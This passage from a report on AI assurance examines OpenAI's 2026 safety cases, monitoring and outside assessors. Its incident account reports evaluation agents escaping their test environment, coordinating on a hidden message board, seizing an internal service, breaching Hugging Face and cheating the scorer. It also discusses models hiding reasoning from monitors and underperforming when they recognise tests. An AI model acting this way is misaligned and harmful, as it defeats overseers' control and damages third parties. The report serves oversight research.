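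The public gets a summary and a report redacted to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The Attorney General would therefore have to rely on the developer's redacted version when deciding whether to pursue a violation. A hospital needs to protect patients' privacy rather than trade secrets, and can give the reviewer more by replacing names with codes and providing full texts only for the sampled runs.

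### Complete packages for unsafe agents

A package can contain all eight parts and still describe an agent that harms people, for example by failing to alert nurses to dangerous symptoms. If the package lists that gap, a careful reader will find it, but a manager who sees only "audit passed" will not know about it.

An audit of compliance makes this mistake easier, because it checks a company against rules it partly wrote. A frontier developer in Illinois sets its own risk thresholds. Even if they are too lenient, the auditor can truthfully report substantial compliance. A single overall grade has a related weakness. Kim and colleagues weight all topics in their matrix equally, although an untested gate matters more than an incomplete description of the business case. They also warn that organisations may use assurance for show, and suggest that researchers study whether publishing the reports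 regularly would discourage this.

Reviewers can protect themselves by running some tests that the company didn't design. With access to the hospital's test environment, a reviewer could change the recorded time of one patient's blood draw to two hours ago, ask about medication through every channel a patient can use, and see what the patient would receive. This takes perhaps a day and can reveal a route to patients that the hospital forgot to list, which reading the package can't do.

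California's SB 813 limits the legal weight of an audit. The state must announce that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

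## Practice at AI laboratories and deploying firms

Most legal duties to let outsiders examine AI systems start in 2027 or later. Until then, AI laboratories largely decide for themselves how to connect requirements, tests, monitors and records. OpenAI is the most instructive case because in 2026 it published a plan for safety cases and a detailed account of a serious failure.

### Safety cases for training runs

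Safety cases usually support a decision to deploy a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies them earlier, to reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI writes that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues.

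The guidelines list practices in three areas. The middle column states the claim that each set of practices would have to support:

| Area | Claim | Practices |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The run doesn't reward misaligned behaviour | People and agents review the training tasks, repair flawed ones and adjust the scoring to penalise cheating |
| Containment | The model can't get out of its test environment | Staff harden the environment and use saved versions of the model to attack it, along with every service the model can reach |
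| Monitoring | If the model misbehaves anyway, somebody notices and stops it | Monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and a run pauses automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time |

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing, describes how OpenAI would review such a case. Someone other than the case's author would write a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team would have to respond. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom could veto the run. If a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI would pause all affected runs. It would store agents' records so that nobody can alter them, and give auditors enough access to check the case.

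This plan includes several connections that assurance stacks often lack. The dissent report serves as a counter-case, and the security flaw triggers revalidation, with a specified response. But evidence in one area can depend on another. If a model recognises that it is being tested, it may not try its hardest to escape, which would make containment look stronger than it is. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also call for developers to track test recognition and set thresholds that block a run.

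In September, much of this was still a plan. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practices, which Bu reported the company was implementing. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. Outsiders can judge that process properly only by reading a completed case together with its dissent report.

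### Requirements in the laboratories' frameworks

The older frameworks tie requirements to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* states that OpenAI won't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. The framework also requires safeguards during development, but only at the next level, "Critical". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly focuses on models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. A research model that nobody plans to release can therefore be exempt from most of these requirements until it reaches the Critical level.

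*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares the frameworks of three laboratories. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic promised an affirmative case that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. High-risk cases would go to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. When a model reaches an alert threshold at Google DeepMind, the company prepares a response plan, which internal safety councils review and approve. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its commitments may now differ.

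An affirmative case resembles an assurance case more than a threshold does, because somebody has to argue that the risk is acceptable. In all three frameworks, though, the decision is made within the company. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison, found that the laboratories planned evaluations during training, before deployment and after it, but only intended to explore options for third-party oversight.

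The thresholds are also hard to check. If a threshold exists only as a description, two reviewers can read the same test results and disagree about whether the model has crossed it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) credited OpenAI with strong external testing but recommended that it make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable. It also recommended assessing the risks of internal use before a model is in broad use, and ending the leadership's power to override OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group.

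### The Hugging Face breach

The July breach shows how these connections work during an incident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The safety of the tests therefore depended mainly on isolation. Agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with agents working on separate tasks.

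OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes what the company saw and how it responded:

| Date | What happened or came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The message board's significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to an evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
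| 5 July | An outage led staff to discover that agents had taken over an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | None until 19 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

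OpenAI staff saw several cases of forbidden internet access about eight weeks before the company realised what its agents had done. Any one of these cases refuted the claim of isolation, but nobody was responsible for connecting them to the claim and deciding whether the evaluations could continue. On 27 June, staff traced the alert to the right evaluation and still let it run, so better logs would not have changed that decision.

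Two employees had also warned OpenAI executives in advance that the company wasn't monitoring models properly during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time. OpenAI's spokesman said the company takes all such concerns seriously but recognises "a need to move faster" on security.

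Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the record of the breach. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events and concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it didn't know which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had the agents' own records but didn't know whom they had attacked. The companies connected their investigations when OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. If agents can act on other companies' systems, event records need identifiers that those companies can recognise.

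The breach also casts doubt on the evidence the evaluation was meant to produce. The agents had to exploit a flaw and retrieve a secret text as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many agents had already obtained the right text by cheating but kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring program also checked their method. A score based on the secret text alone would have counted their cheating as skill, a problem similar to the corrupt successes in customer service.

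The test design contributed to the problem. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. In a hazard analysis of the test itself, the designers might have asked what a persistent agent would do when it couldn't succeed. The obvious requirement would be a permitted way for the agent to stop.

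OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly in their reasoning that they might be outside the scope of their task. But OpenAI had used hindsight from this incident to improve the monitor's detection of such behaviour, so the result is only weak evidence of how the monitor would do on a new kind of incident. OpenAI's claim also assumes that the team would have acted on the alert, and the June alert came two weeks before the breach but did not prevent it.

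### From an alert to a stopped run

Before July, OpenAI had mostly monitored the reasoning of coding agents used inside the company, not research runs. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes this pause as an immediate halt. But according to OpenAI's technical report, people still had to decide whether to pause in August, and the company was still developing software to stop evaluations when nobody answered an alert.

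The events Hugging Face reconstructed took place over a weekend, at an average of roughly 350 an hour. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that stops further model output within 35 seconds of a stop command. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team doesn't have to build its own switch. The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the command, which nobody did in June.

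The new isolation also failed on 20 September, when a research model in training got limited internet access despite the network restrictions. OpenAI responded far more strongly than in June, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Eight days after the incident, it published its guidelines for safety cases, and in November it said that it no longer relied on isolation alone.

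In August, OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment and had checked its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Claims in an assurance stack should work this way, with the activity waiting until the evidence is sufficient. But without fixed criteria for sufficient evidence, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI resumed the run because the evidence had improved or because the schedule was slipping.

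In another incident, OpenAI gave some employees access to a model built for long tasks and saw failures that its earlier evaluations had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring of whole trajectories and then restored limited access. Ge and colleagues had found no study that built a path from maintenance back to requirements. OpenAI's account describes part of such a path at one company, though it leads to new tests and monitors rather than revised requirements.

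Other laboratories have had similar failures. According to the New York Times report, Google, Meta and Anthropic all disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. The report also counts about a dozen incidents at OpenAI, including attempts to breach US government websites. The cases differ in severity, but in each the company learned late that its claim of isolation was false. An indicator for that claim should therefore check traffic outside the test environment, not only records from inside it.

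### Monitoring reasoning that is harder to read

Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. This works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is about to do. OpenAI calls this property monitorability and defines it as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor. Mediafax reported this in *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, an article about three safety researchers OpenAI had fired. The researchers had warned that such reasoning could become opaque to human supervisors.

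For an assurance case, this change of model invalidates the monitor's measured error rate. As an invented example, suppose a monitor caught 90% of inserted violations with the old model and catches 70% with the new one. It would then miss three times as many violations, and a month without alarms would be much weaker evidence of good behaviour. The agents in the July breach were highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the scoring program, so OpenAI's finding that its monitoring would have caught them early can't support the same claim about Astra without new tests.

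Other evidence depends less on the written reasoning. Tool-call gates and network isolation tests work the same way whatever the model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that examine actions as well as reasoning. This gives the monitor more evidence, but someone still has to measure how often the whole system misses a violation when the reasoning is uninformative.

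Training can make the problem worse if a scoring program sees a model's reasoning and rewards it, because the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. OpenAI therefore tells developers in its guidelines to hide the reasoning from automated graders. It accidentally broke this rule in some training of recent models, analysed the consequences and concluded that monitorability had not suffered. Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review is a useful example of an outsider examining the evidence for one specific claim.

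InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed capability thresholds that all laboratories would share. Before a model crossed a threshold, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, because OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

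The proposal's weak point is how to tell that a model is near a threshold. OpenAI prefers to combine perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other evaluations. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds.

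### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators could check such claims if they had enough access. Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. In October, Anthropic announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. Anthropic's employees should share information with them, except on topics such as the design of its models. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, adds that OpenAI had run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, and that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

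On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can examine saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to staff. Apollo has the most clearly defined task. Six people will spend four months assessing four claims about whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company:

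| Claim | What could undermine it |
|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training tasks or scoring programs that nobody examined |
| Strong tests and attacks do not elicit subversion | Models that recognise a test |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Attempts that the monitors missed |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Models whose written reasoning leaves out their plans |

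This is more useful than a general verdict on safety, because each claim can fail separately. The claims also depend on each other. If monitors can't detect subversive reasoning, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence that no model has attempted subversion. Apollo would therefore have to determine whether monitors can detect such reasoning before it could rely much on the records.

The publication rules matter as much as access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions limit what readers can judge. It can publish employees' statements only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently, and it may report when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

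In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the four assessors good choices but argues that these agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presents the arrangement as fulfilling its separate commitments under the voluntary White House accord. The accord covers both internal controls and outside auditors, but it cannot be enforced in court.

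Conversations with staff are also less useful if employees don't know what they may say. OpenAI fired the three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, including in contacts with an outside safety researcher. They dispute this account and believe they lost their jobs because of their safety advocacy. OpenAI denies that their advocacy was the reason and says it agrees with them that monitorability is important, according to a statement carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Whoever is right, the embedded assessors need written rules on what employees can tell them. The planned dissent reports also depend on employees who are willing to argue against a training run their superiors want.

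### What monitoring costs, and what firms can reuse

OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used to run the models it watches. This is far below the four to eight times found for a large monitor that reads every step, probably in large part because the monitoring is staged. Classifiers that need little computing power inspect everything, and investigators that need more examine only what the classifiers flag. The company's estimate leaves out the largest burdens, which are the substantial engineering work it reports and its pauses. In 2026 these included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release and an 11-day pause after the September incident.

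A firm that buys a model doesn't have to build every safeguard itself, because some come with the product. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an "auto-review" feature has another model examine actions that need special permission, then blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the July incident. It also found that models tried to compromise infrastructure less than 1% as often with Codex's normal instructions and surrounding software as without them.

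These are a vendor's results on one cybersecurity evaluation. "Most" is not a precise detection rate, and a firm would also need to know how often the reviewer blocks harmless actions. The results apply to Codex as OpenAI configured it. A hospital using the same model in a different deployment would have to insert violations of its own rules and see which ones the reviewer catches.

Someone at the firm also has to receive the alarms. At the aerospace company that Levy and Berger studied, nobody could say who would find out if the legal department's agent stopped working correctly. Round-the-clock monitoring by the model's supplier would not have solved this, because the supplier doesn't know which documents the lawyers rely on or what a correct answer to their questions looks like.
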